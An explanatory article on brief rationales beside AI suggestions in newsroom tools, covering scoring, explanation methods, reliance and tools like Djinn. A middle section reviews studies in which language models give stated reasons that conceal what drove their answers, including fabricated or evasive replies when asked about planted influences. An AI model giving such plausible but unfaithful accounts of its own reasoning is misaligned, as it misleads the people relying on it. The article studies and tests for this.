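# Explanations for AI suggestions in newsroom tools: do brief rationales help journalists trust and correct them?

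## What do newsroom recommenders suggest, and what is a rationale?

A newsroom recommender is software that selects or ranks items for journalists to consider, or for a news site to display under editors' supervision. The items can be council papers, press releases, social-media posts, or articles the newsroom has already published. Each item it recommends is a suggestion. Some recommenders also show a rationale beside the suggestion, which is a reason for it in one or a few sentences.

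Newsroom recommenders exist because there is more to read than any newsroom can read. Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, matched ten years of proposals before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, with articles in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. A typical meeting took up 50 to 60 proposals, and the *Chronicle* covered one to three of them. Software can do the first sift, but Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, observe that discovery tools often take over this gatekeeping, the work of deciding what reporters see, without making clear how they do it. Rationales are one answer to that complaint, but they are a good one only if journalists choose better with them than without them.

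### From source to editor

In an invented example, the town of Eastmere publishes 58 papers before a council meeting. Paper 41 is a 64-page planning file titled "Amendment to zoning plan 7B". The amendment would let the town build a primary school beside a former landfill, and an annex on page 52 lists methane readings above the safety limit in two of five test wells.

The software first has to collect the document. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built for a reporter who covers generative AI in newsrooms. Once a day, it collected links from Google Alerts feeds and extracted the text of each linked page. A municipal tool would check the council's calendar instead. Mistakes at this stage are invisible later. If the annex is a scanned image that the software cannot read, it will miss the methane, and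 no rationale will mention it.

The next element is a newsworthiness score, which estimates how much the item deserves coverage. Hagar and colleagues had a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, rate each text from 1 to 5 using written criteria. These were relevance to current issues, the number of people affected, potential for controversy, and whether a general audience could understand the text, which counted double. Spangher and colleagues instead trained a model on proposals that the *Chronicle* had or had not covered, so that it estimated how likely the paper was to cover a new one. They gave it the proposal's text, the number of earlier meetings and articles about the proposal, the length of the discussion, and a sample of the public comments. Words like "housing" and "health" were more common in proposals the paper covered, while "contract" and "settlement" were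 more common in those it ignored.

Both of these numbers could appear on a screen as "newsworthiness", but one estimates how well an item fits a stated list of news values, and the other how closely it resembles past coverage. Paper 41 might score high on the first and low on the second if the local newspaper has seldom covered zoning amendments. Other tools use narrower tests. *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes Newsworthy, which looks for outliers in numerical data such as house prices, and ClaimBuster, which picks out politicians' claims for fact-checkers. *Reuters Tracer* (2017) describes a system that ranked events on social media, using a scale its developers took from Reuters journalists: newsworthy for a global agency, newsworthy for local media, or not newsworthy.

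The software then sorts the items and cuts the list, to ten per meeting in the San Francisco study. An item's rank depends on the other items as well as its own score, so a rationale about the item alone leaves out part of the reason for its rank. With the same score, Paper 41 could rank third in a week with few strong papers and fourteenth, below the cutoff, in a week with many.

The output an editor sees may be quite plain. In Hagar and colleagues' pipeline, editors saw a spreadsheet with a summary, ratings, and notes on strengths, challenges and newsroom impact. The prompt also requested one sentence justifying each article's usefulness rating. That sentence is a rationale, although the published output format has no field for it. Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee (2021) built a richer interface that brought together algorithmic, crowdsourced and expert evaluations to help journalists decide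 which leads to pursue. Eight professional journalists used it over an extended period.

The editor can then assign the story, keep it for later, or overrule the recommender, which means rejecting that one suggestion. Many interfaces let her overrule the recommender but give her no way to adjust it so that its later suggestions differ.

### Finding leads and placing articles

The tools described so far find leads, which are raw material that might become a story. Djinn, which Norwegian local newspapers use to rank municipal documents, is also one of these tools. Other recommenders place finished articles on a homepage, in a newsletter or beside another story.

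For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. One organisation could run the same recommendation engine on its front page and in a box below an article. Another had partly automated a newsletter that editors used to compile by hand. Bastian and colleagues sort recommendation methods into popularity (the "most read" box), collaborative filtering (what readers with similar habits have read), similarity of content, and mixtures of these.

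In many of these systems, editors do not approve each suggestion. They control the output through business rules, which are fixed instructions such as an expiry time for weather stories, and they step in after something has gone wrong. One interviewee told Kareem and colleagues about a recommender that linked an article on arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one on Holocaust Memorial Day only because both concerned Jewish people. The editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate.

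The value of a rationale differs between the families mostly because their mistakes have different consequences. A reporter who follows a bad lead loses an afternoon, and she will normally find out before anything goes to print. A bad placement may reach readers before any editor has looked at it. Omissions matter more with leads, because a lead that nobody noticed may never become an article, while readers can still search for an article missing from the homepage.

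Decisions about where to place stories can also be used to suggest what to investigate. *NewsHomepages* (2025) reports an experiment in which models trained on the layouts of news homepages ranked San Francisco policy proposals as possible leads, and a language model then summarised the top ten.

### Six ways to explain one suggestion

An explanation is any information about why a system produced an output, and a rationale is one kind of explanation. The invented entries below show what an editor in Eastmere might see beside paper 41.

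| Form | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Keywords | landfill, methane, primary school, rezoning |
| A score for each news value | Impact 5, controversy 4, timeliness 3, general interest 4 |
| Similar past stories | "Nursery closes after gas seeps from old dump" (2019) |
| Quoted passage | "Methane exceeded the limit value in wells 2 and 5" (annex C, page 52) |
| Free-text rationale | The council would approve a school beside a former landfill although its own survey found methane above the limit in two of five wells. |
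| Overall accuracy | Last quarter, editors judged 7 in 10 suggestions worth pursuing. |

Keywords give her the topic, but she has to guess the story. The separate scores let her see where she disagrees: she may think the methane deserves a 5 for controversy, or that the tool overrates controversy in general. But she can't check "Impact 5" without reading the file. Links to past stories have some support from practice. In *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation*, Atreja, Srinath and colleagues (2023) studied journalists who mostly picked newsletter items by hand, and proposed that a tool attach similar earlier stories to help them add context. For paper 41, the 2019 story supplies a precedent, but it could mislead her if the two sites have nothing in common beyond the word "gas".

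The quoted passage is the easiest to verify, since she can open page 52 and look, but it can leave out important context. If page 53 reports that the readings fell to normal once the town had installed vents, the quotation is still accurate but there is little left of the story. A free-text rationale saves the reader the most work, because it connects the school, the landfill and the survey in one sentence. However, it reads just as smoothly when the connection is wrong, and it can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reporting what determined the score. The accuracy figure is not specific to paper 41, but it is the only entry in the table that gives her a reason to doubt the other five.

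There is a practical case for keeping rationales short. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff chose brief explanations for their experiments partly because people who review many options need brevity, and they note that listing many features slows decisions. The same reasoning applies to an editor with ten suggestions to review before the morning meeting.

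### What an explanation is for

Tintarev and Masthoff also drew up the list of aims that most later work on recommenders uses. There are seven:

- transparency: show how the recommender arrives at its suggestions
- scrutability: give people a way to point out its mistakes
- trust: make people more confident in it
- effectiveness: improve the choices people make
- persuasiveness: get people to take up the item
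- efficiency: shorten the time a choice takes
- satisfaction: make the tool pleasanter or less of an effort to use

An explanation can serve some of these aims and fail at others. They point out that "It is a funny comedy" may help a person choose a film even when the system picked it because people with similar tastes had liked it, so the explanation is effective but not transparent. In their own four studies, with films and cameras, they unexpectedly found that tailoring the explanation to a person's tastes made it less effective, though it may have improved satisfaction. They measured effectiveness by having participants rate an item from the explanation alone and again after trying it or, in most of the studies, reading reviews of it. A smaller gap between the two ratings meant a more effective explanation.

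*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that an explanation need not raise trust if it reveals undesirable behaviour. If the Eastmere tool had ranked paper 41 highly because stories about schools attract clicks, an honest rationale giving that reason might well have lowered the editor's confidence, and rightly so.

The conflict that matters most in a newsroom is between persuasiveness and effectiveness. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, treats effectiveness as the user's interest and persuasiveness as the provider's. In a newsroom the provider may be an outside vendor or a product team with adoption targets, and either would be glad to see more clicks on "accept". (The same survey uses "scrutability" for whether an explanation matches the recommendation exactly, so two studies that both report on scrutability may have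 measured different things.)

Users' ratings do not separate these aims well. For *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) had crowdworkers recommend films to strangers and write explanations, each with one of the seven aims in mind. The recipients, 107 of whom gave valid responses, then rated the explanations on all seven. Ratings for persuasiveness and trust were correlated, while those for transparency and scrutability were more distinct. For comparison, recipients also rated a neutral synopsis from a search engine, which gave no reason for the recommendation. When they judged one film at a time, the synopsis scored 3.24 out of 4 for trust, almost the same as the best explanations (3.25), but scored lowest for transparency (2.76). Choosing a film is very different from reading a council agenda, but a newsroom that asks its editors whether a rationale "helps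 them trust the suggestion" may largely be measuring how appealing the text is.

### Trust, reliance and a hundred suggestions

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in the system. Reliance is whether the person follows or rejects its suggestions. An editor may call the tool unreliable in a survey and still take its top three items. Reliance goes wrong when a person follows a bad suggestion or rejects a good one.

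| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The editor follows it** | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| **The editor rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct decision |

Calibrated reliance means following suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. More trust helps with this only if it rises more for right suggestions than for wrong ones.

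A newsroom could easily miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. An editor receives 100 suggestions, of which 70 are good. In one scenario she reviews them without rationales, and in the other she reviews them with rationales.

| | Of 70 good suggestions | Of 30 bad suggestions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationales | accepts 56, rejects 14 | accepts 9, rejects 21 | 77 |
| With rationales | accepts 66, rejects 4 | accepts 18, rejects 12 | 78 |

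Acceptance rises from 65 to 84, but the number of right decisions rises by only one. Under-reliance falls from 20% of the good suggestions to about 6%, while over-reliance doubles from 30% of the bad suggestions to 60%. Tintarev and Masthoff argue that counting accepted recommendations generally seems to measure persuasiveness rather than effectiveness.

The rationales carried a little information, but most of the change came from her greater readiness to accept suggestions. If she keeps everything she accepted the first time, the 19 extra acceptances come from the 35 suggestions she had rejected, 14 of which were good. Picking 19 of those 35 at random would give her seven or eight good ones on average, and with rationales she gets ten.

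Whether that readiness is welcome depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With rationales, she misses ten fewer good stories but accepts nine more bad suggestions. If she is looking for leads and a missed story is as harmful as a wasted afternoon, she does slightly better with rationales. She does much better if a missed story is five times as harmful, as missing the methane at Eastmere might be. On a homepage, rationales can do more harm than good. If a bad placement is twice as harmful as a missed good one, the total harm rises from 32 units without rationales (9 × 2 + 14) to 40 with them (18 × 2 + 4), even though she makes one more right decision.

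## How is a rationale produced, and does it give the real reason?

Software can build a rationale from the calculation behind a suggestion or write one separately. A rationale taken from the calculation is more likely to give the real reason, but the calculation may contain nothing an editor would recognise as a reason.

### Reading the weights of a simple model

In the simplest models, the score is a sum or product of a few known numbers, so anyone can see how much each one contributed. Naive Bayes, which spam filters have used for decades, is an example.

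Suppose Eastmere's newspaper has kept its old council papers and marked the ones it covered. For each word, the software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the word's frequency in covered papers divided by its frequency in ignored ones. "Bridge" occurs three times as often in covered papers, so its ratio is 3. The ratio for "closure" is 2. "Committee" is typical of routine business and occurs only half as often in covered papers, so its ratio is 0.5.

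A new paper contains all three words. The software starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds that the newspaper would cover a paper before anyone looks at its words, and multiplies them by each ratio. If the prior odds are even, the result is:

1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3

The odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. (Whether papers with a score of 75% really deserve coverage three times in four is a separate matter.)

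A rationale might read "Suggested because it mentions a bridge and a closure". Both words raised the score, but the rationale leaves out the evidence against. The word "committee" exactly cancels "closure", so the paper scored 75%, the same as a paper with only the word "bridge". An editor who worked from the two words in the rationale would arrive at odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

A list of keywords leaves out the prior odds, which can matter more than any of the words. The three words give 75% if the prior odds are even, but that is a generous assumption. If a newspaper covers two of every 56 papers, roughly the rate in the San Francisco data, the prior odds are 1 to 27, and the same words raise them only to 1 to 9, or 10%. The editor would see the same keywords in both cases.

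The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently. If "closure" almost always appears alongside "bridge" in council papers, it adds almost no information, but the software still doubles the odds for it. Without that doubling, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A rationale that listed every weight would describe the calculation accurately, even though the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

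Simple models still have a practical advantage, which *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates with a clinic scenario. In a linear score, changing one blood-test result from normal to elevated always adds exactly 1.0. When a staff member asks a language-model assistant what the opposite change would do, the assistant replies that the effect depends on the overall picture.

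### Estimating contributions afterwards

Most current models have too many weights for anyone to read. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, avoid this problem by changing the input and recording what happens to the score.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of one document, deleting some words at random from each. The large model scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those scores, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation, for instance "methane +0.3, school +0.2, parking −0.1". They describe how the large model behaves around this one document and may not hold for the next.

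SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model gives paper 41 a score of 0.2 with neither "school" nor "methane" in it, 0.3 with either word alone, and 0.8 with both. Adding "school" first raises the score by 0.1, while adding it after "methane" raises it by 0.5. SHAP averages the two, so "school" contributes 0.3. By the same calculation, "methane" also contributes 0.3, and together they account for the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8. With 20 words there are more than a million combinations, so practical versions usually rely on a sample or a shortcut.

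"School +0.3, methane +0.3" is correct as an average, but it looks as though either word alone would add 0.3, when most of the score came from the combination. A document with random words missing may also resemble nothing in the model's training data, so its score can be a poor guide to how the model treats real documents. Because the sampling is random, two runs can give different explanations. Finally, a person or program must turn the numbers into a sentence, which can introduce a connection that the numbers don't support.

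### Describing articles with named features

Developers can also build the recommender on features that have names. Vos, Yates and de Rijke (2026), in *LSNR*, built a news recommender that represents each article by weights on ordinary vocabulary words. In their English data set, an average article has about 23 words with a weight above zero. Some of these words do not occur in the text. For example, an article that invites readers to "shop" can get a weight for "buying". The system builds a similar profile of each reader from the articles they have clicked. To score an article, it multiplies the two weights for every word that the article and the profile share and adds up the results, so the words behind a score are visible.

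For readers with a full history, LSNR's accuracy was within about half a percent of the best conventional recommenders on the English data and 2 to 3% below them on Danish data. But the words in its reader profiles can be very strange. One sample reader mostly clicked on food stories, yet the heaviest words in that reader's profile were "librarian" (0.24), "kitchen" (0.22) and "demolished" (0.16). If an article had equal weights on "librarian" and "kitchen", "librarian" would contribute more to its score. Vos and colleagues caution that the weights need not follow the words' meanings, and they leave testing whether people can usefully inspect or edit the profiles to future work.

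*The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, uses features that are closer to topics. *Segment-Aware Analytics for Real-Time Editorial Support in Media Groups* (Spišák, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. A language model first turns each article into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its meaning but nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents that list with only a few active features, from which it must be able to rebuild the original list closely. The system keeps each article's five strongest features. To name a feature, a language model takes all the articles that have it among their top five and writes a title for the group from their headlines and other metadata. One comment piece about the Attorney General had a strong feature named "Controversies Over Justice and Political Power" and a weaker one about Labour's tax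 and welfare policies.

Editors see these names on dashboards that track how topics are performing, not as reasons for single suggestions. A tool could easily present them as rationales, but the feature might have had little effect on the ranking, or the name might not fit the feature, which an editor who sees only the name could not detect. Spišák and colleagues report inconsistent naming, and topics that split into several fragments. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar technique, in which a language model compares ten phrases that activate a feature with ten that do not and writes a label for the difference. In one analysis they relabelled the top 200 features to reduce the effect of bad labels.

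### Asking a language model for a score and a reason

The easiest method to build, and the one Hagar and colleagues used, is to prompt a language model for both a score and a reason. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and the text so far, so the reason can contribute to the score only if it comes first. Even then, the score may still depend mostly on something else in the document.

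Asking for a reason can also change the answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested language models on risky choices, with and without a request for an explanation. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most of the conversational models chose more like an ideal rational agent. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often undid part of this improvement, and both kinds of request made Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices less rational. Making risky choices is very different from ranking council papers, but a newsroom that adds a rationale field to its prompt should check whether the ranking has changed.

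### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the output and plausible if it sounds convincing, and it can be one without the other. "Suggested because this reader's profile contains 'librarian'" could be faithful to LSNR's calculation, but no editor would believe it. The sentence about the Eastmere school and the methane is convincing, but it would be just as convincing if the model had scored paper 41 highly only because it contained the word "school".

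An editor can judge whether a rationale is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the rationale relates to a calculation she doesn't see. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the two separately in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They ask a model to edit a text in a way that would change the model's answer. The edit is faithful if the answer does change. They measure plausibility by comparing the edit with the passages that human annotators had marked as reasons.

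### Do language models' stated reasons match what drove their answers?

A model's rationale often does not give the real reason for its suggestion. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant an influence on the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) summarise earlier work in which models used hidden cues to reach their answers but left those cues out of their stated reasoning.

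Their own experiment resembles a newsroom recommender because it asks for a verdict with a short reason. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document and explained their choice in two to four sentences. In most tests the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so they differed little. The researchers then added labels stating that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software. When they first showed the labels the wrong way round and then corrected them, the models changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, although the summaries were unchanged. The explanations shifted with the labels too, even where the verdict stayed the same. In a newsroom, the word "URGENT" at the top of a press release might act like such a label, raising the score while the model gives public impact as its reason.

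Tapwal and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first, telling the models to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, made almost no difference to how often they changed their verdict. It even did harm when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, as 48 to 70% of the explanations then favoured the padded version, compared with 30 to 55% without the criteria. A list of news values in the prompt may therefore offer little protection. The second remedy worked. The model had to quote its evidence first, leave those notes unchanged, and score only from them, which reduced changed verdicts to between 5 and 22%. The models were small and the study gives no confidence intervals, so these figures may not carry over to the larger models newsrooms can buy today.

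Larger models seem to give better explanations of their answers. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) reviews research on edits that models propose to change their own answers. Many of these edits fail to change the answer or are much bigger than necessary, but Kalyvas and colleagues found fewer such failures in larger models. The same review cites a 2026 paper by Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, who found that the content of a written explanation was mostly not enough to account for the model's output.

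*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what counts as unfaithful, arguing that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The objection partly holds for rationales, because one sentence has to leave out most of what affected a score, but it is weaker when someone asks about the omission and gets a false answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a line of reasoning in the text that a model produces before its answer, so that the model would leave an expected item out of a list. They then asked the model why the item was missing and sorted the replies into disclosure, fabrication and evasion. As the title indicates, the planted text changed the answers, but the models' replies did not disclose it.

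*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that there are still few methods for making explanations more faithful, and proposes training models on the results of tests like these. For now, a newsroom can find out how faithful its tool's rationales are only by testing them.

### A test that a newsroom can run

The simplest test of a rationale is to change the fact it cites and see whether the score changes. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. A cited factor is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same when the factor remains and the other changeable information is removed.

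For paper 41, the tester makes a copy in which the methane is below the limit in all five wells, changing every mention of the readings so that the file doesn't contradict itself. She makes another copy with an irrelevant change, such as a new name for the surveying firm, and a third that keeps only the passages the rationale relies on. She runs each version several times, because a fall from 5 to 4 between two runs could be chance. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same model can give different outputs and different explanations for the same input.

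The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version of paper 41 | Average score over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 |
| Methane below the limit in all wells | 3.0 |
| Surveying firm renamed | 4.7 |
| Only the school, landfill and methane passages kept | 4.6 |

The methane clearly mattered here, because the score fell by 1.8, compared with 0.1 for the irrelevant change. The tester should also read the ten rationales for the original. If only six mention methane, it was partly luck that the editor saw one that did.

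The rationale could have been true even if the score had not moved. Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain denials made by fixed rules, so the real reasons were known exactly. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. That was correct, but the family would still be turned down if it reduced its assets and applied again. Of 17,859 explanations that fully cited at least one true reason, 37% mentioned nothing the applicant could change to reverse the decision.

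The same thing can happen in Eastmere. If paper 41 also revealed that the school would cost twice its budget, the score might stay at 4.8 even if the tester removed the methane, because the overspend was enough by itself. The tester would have to change both facts together to find out. Prompting the model to give every reason also helps. In Arunkumar V's experiments, this improved the explanations of all 14 open models that had clear room for improvement, but made them longer, which is awkward for a tool meant to give brief ones.

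A fall in the score does not prove that the rationale is faithful either. It shows that the methane passage affected the score, but not that it did so for the reason the rationale gives. Any phrase like "above the limit" might raise the score. The tester could replace the methane with a car park whose use is above the limit, and if the score stays near 4.8, the danger to children had little to do with it. The rationale may also leave out a stronger influence than the one it cites, which is why Pawar and colleagues test uncited factors too. The result also applies only to one document and one version of the model. Tapwal and colleagues describe passing their own test, in which irrelevant labels must make no difference, as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a reliable explanation.

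### Can an unfaithful rationale still help?

Suppose the test shows that the word "school" produced paper 41's score and that the methane made no difference. The editor can still turn to page 52, find the readings and assign the story. For that one decision, being able to check the facts matters more than whether they explain the score.

This works best for leads, where the facts are in the document. If a homepage tool recommends an article because "readers of this story also read it", the evidence is in click data that the editor normally can't inspect, so she depends on the rationale giving the tool's real reason.

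Even with leads, checking the cited facts does not reveal what the rationale leaves out, such as vents that have since solved the methane problem. A model that has to justify a score of 5 may well cite only the facts that support it.

An unfaithful rationale can also mislead her about how the tool works. After several rationales about pollution, she may conclude that the tool is good at finding pollution and stop skimming the rest of the agenda for it. If the tool actually responds to the word "school", a contaminated site next to a warehouse will rank far down the list, where she will not see it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives some support for this concern. Its participants predicted a model's answers best when the explanation stated a criterion the model really applied, and persuasive explanations that were uninformative about the model's behaviour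 could distract them.

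## What do newsrooms show journalists, and what do journalists ask for?

Few of the newsrooms researchers have described give a reason for each AI suggestion. Journalists are more likely to get a dashboard, a summary of the document, or a meeting with the engineers. When researchers ask what they want, journalists mostly ask for sources they can check and alerts they can set up themselves.

### Dashboards for editors

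The broadest evidence comes from Kareem and colleagues' interviews with 15 people, none of them journalists, at nine news organisations in Europe and North America.

No participant from the nine organisations reported that their workplace used explainability algorithms, such as LIME or SHAP, for any purpose. But participants did not always know what their workplaces used, and one of the product staff guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Many participants also took "explainable AI" to mean labels for the public, like those on Netflix, so they may not have been thinking of tools for their own work.

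When a recommender went wrong, engineers mostly checked it by hand. Some picked a few users and looked at what the model had recommended to them. One team rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 so that other IT staff could tell a high score from a low one. Another engineer had tried a chatbot for debugging, but finding its mistakes took longer than the work probably would have taken without it.

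Three organisations had dashboards that they used with the newsroom:

- At one, editors who joined a project could see which features mattered to the model and look up individual articles. Some had expected an article to do much better, and the data showed that it had not attracted the young readers they had in mind.
- Another used measures of diversity and coverage, along with purpose-built visualisations that let editors review recommendations and spot inappropriate pairings.
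- At the third, a member of the product team used dashboards and reports to show colleagues, with real data, how the system represented the organisation's values.

A dashboard can reveal gaps in overall coverage that rationales for individual suggestions can't. If a homepage has shown nothing from the northern suburbs for a week, there may still be a good reason for each suggestion. The editors who expected an article to do better were also asking why the recommender had not favoured it. A rationale appears beside a suggestion, so it can't explain why an article was never suggested.

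Journalists can recognise some mistakes without an explanation. The data scientist who praised the visualisations also described an article about the synagogue attack being paired with one about Holocaust Memorial Day. By that account, the editors objected to the pairing itself, which anyone could judge by seeing the two articles together. A rationale such as "both articles concern Jewish people" would have helped the engineers more than the editors, because it would have shown the engineers what to fix.

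A true rationale can also mislead. One engineer pointed out that "most read" lists usually count the past 24 hours, so at four in the afternoon the top article may be yesterday's favorite. The label "most read in the past 24 hours" would be faithful, but an editor who took it as a sign of what readers want now could promote a stale story.

### Reasons for and against explaining

Kareem and colleagues mostly heard objections to explanations for readers, and some of these apply to journalists less than others. The most common objection was that nobody asks for explanations. At one organisation, only one person, a student, got in touch during the recommender's first year. But readers can ignore a recommendation, while an editor choosing leads has to decide about each one, so readers' indifference is weak evidence of what editors want.

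Some participants worried that explanations would prompt complaints from readers. Inside a newsroom, complaints are useful because engineers may not otherwise learn that a pairing was offensive. Another participant compared explanations to controls that news sites once gave readers but later withdrew because they made it harder to promote stories the sites thought important. That objection becomes a reason to give explanations to editors, since they are the ones trying to promote those stories.

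Two objections also apply fully here. Explaining every recommendation could cause information overload. Explanations can also be done badly or manipulated, and a rationale that a language model writes to justify its own score is clearly at risk of this.

One engineer's organisation saw less need to explain its recommendations because it did not personalise them. That may be reasonable for a box of similar articles, but it would not be for a language model that scores council papers, because the reasons for its scores are hidden even if every reporter sees the same list.

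The obstacle was often a lack of time or staff. One data science team had four members, and several participants who liked the idea of explanations had put other projects first.

The main argument in favour was that explanations matter more as automation spreads. One engineer expected that as the recommender took over more of the front page, both staff and readers would need to know what it was doing. Kareem and colleagues recommend starting with dashboards for editors, and planning explanations together with business rules so that staff can trace when a rule has taken effect. Such explanations would be easy to produce and exact. For example, if a rule removes weather stories after 12 hours, "removed because it is more than 12 hours old" is the real reason.

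They would also be useful because an organisation can end up with several versions of the same rule. At one organisation, separate teams had each written their own rules for filtering out political programmes. The rules were similar but not identical, so an editor could not assume that two recommenders left out the same programmes.

The case for dashboards still relies on statements from people who build or manage these systems. Kareem and colleagues did not measure whether editors made better decisions with a dashboard than without one, and they call for research with editors.

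### Principles and practice at the BBC

A newsroom can commit to providing explanations without deciding who will provide them. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 BBC employees between September and December 2023 and ran a workshop with six participants. Only three of the 22 were editorial leads, and the rest were designers, data specialists, lawyers and staff responsible for AI policy. The BBC already had written principles for machine learning, including transparency, and was drafting new ones for AI.

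Staff broadly supported the principles but disagreed about whose job it was to apply them. Some named the AI policy group, and others the lawyers or the editorial policy team. One designer didn't know, and another member of staff said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". A member of the AI policy group said some teams began to think about explainability only when they had a prototype. By then, a team may already have chosen a model whose features have no names, so any rationale will have to be an estimate or be written separately.

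The BBC explained its recommenders internally. Technical teams held regular demonstrations for editorial staff and kept "decision logs", for example when they built a function for pinning items in BBC Sounds, its audio app. Both explain why the developers built the system as they did, rather than why it put one programme after another.

One editorial lead gave the example of a BBC recommender suggesting a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. The BBC's recommenders relied mostly on collaborative filtering, so the reason may have been that many of the same people watched both. "Viewers of this documentary also watched" would then have been a faithful rationale for a suggestion that risked breaching the editorial guidelines. The editorial teams cared whether recommendations were accurate, impartial and fitting, and click data can't establish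 any of those.

Respondents told Cools that the BBC put more effort into explaining its systems to audiences than to its own staff. A designer was working on explanations for audiences at four levels of detail, from basic information to raw data for specialists. A newsroom could do the same for its staff, giving the editor one sentence before the morning meeting and giving whoever investigates a mistake the full set of scores.

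Staff also described an outside supplier that did not want to disclose how its tool worked. If such a supplier lets a newsroom submit test documents, the newsroom can still edit a fact in one and see whether the score changes.

These interviews describe the BBC at a time when it did not allow staff to use tools like ChatGPT for their work. In January 2024 it introduced a governance framework meant to clarify responsibilities. The recommenders that staff discussed mostly served viewers and listeners, not reporters looking for leads.

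### Djinn

Djinn, the Norwegian tool for municipal documents, is much closer to the Eastmere example. It began at iTromsø, a local newspaper with about 25 editorial staff. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes how reporters there spent two to three hours a day searching municipal archives and missed stories partly because they had to judge documents by their titles. An Eastmere reporter would have the same trouble with a document titled "Amendment to zoning plan 7B".

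About 15 people worked on the first version, five of them from the newsroom. They started with a full-day workshop and had a prototype in about two months. The software collects more than 12,000 PDFs a month, ranks them, extracts key information and writes summaries. Reporters can also follow topics and create their own searches.

Journalists helped decide what counts as newsworthy. Henriksson (2025), in *A small Norwegian newsroom punches above its weight*, reports that they contributed to the scoring system behind the ranking. Autentika's *iTromsø empowering local journalism with AI* adds that the team defined news values for building and housing stories, which language models then applied to the archives. But in IBM's *iTromsø of Polaris Media* (2023), the newspaper's editor, Trond Haakensen, says the model ranks documents using feedback from its users. A document could therefore rank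 high because it fits the stated news values, because it resembles documents reporters have liked before, or both, and a rationale could show the reporter which of these applies.

It is unclear whether Djinn explains its rankings. The published descriptions cover the ranking, the summaries and the key information, but none mentions a reason for each document's rank. In *Why some journalists are embracing AI after all*, Nicoud quotes Silvia Podestà, a designer at IBM, which helped build Djinn, as saying that journalists took to the tool because it was "well-explainable" and designed around them. Podestà does not say what the tool explains or how. She may mean that it shows explanations on the screen, or only that reporters understood the criteria because they had helped write them.

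A summary can't replace a rationale. Haakensen says that even minor cases such as address changes can become engaging stories. If an address change ranked third, a reporter could learn from a summary which building was affected, but not why the software had placed the case above a permit for a new hotel. She might mistake the summary for the reason, dismiss a good lead, or waste a morning looking for a story that isn't there.

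### How much time does Djinn save?

Lars Adrian Giske, who led Djinn's development at iTromsø, made the best-known claim about the tool, that it cut two hours of searching to five minutes. Other accounts, including IBM's *How iTromsø and Polaris Media advance the journalistic mission through AI scaling* (2026), give different figures.

| Account | Time before | Time with Djinn | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
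| Giske, quoted by Henriksson | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 96% |
| Online News Association | 2–3 hours a day | 10 minutes a day | 92–94% |
| IBM in 2026 | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 88% (IBM's own figure is 80%) |

The percentages in the table follow from the times. Nicoud gives a reduction of 94% without the times. None of these accounts explains who measured the time or how, and most of the figures come from the tool's developers or their partners. The saving is probably large, because reading a ranked list of summaries is quicker than opening files one by one. But the difference between five minutes and fifteen matters when estimating how long a reporter spends on each suggestion.

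Time saved also doesn't show which documents the reporter never saw. IBM says newsrooms now overlook fewer cases, but gives no number. To get one, somebody would have to read a sample of the documents Djinn ranked low.

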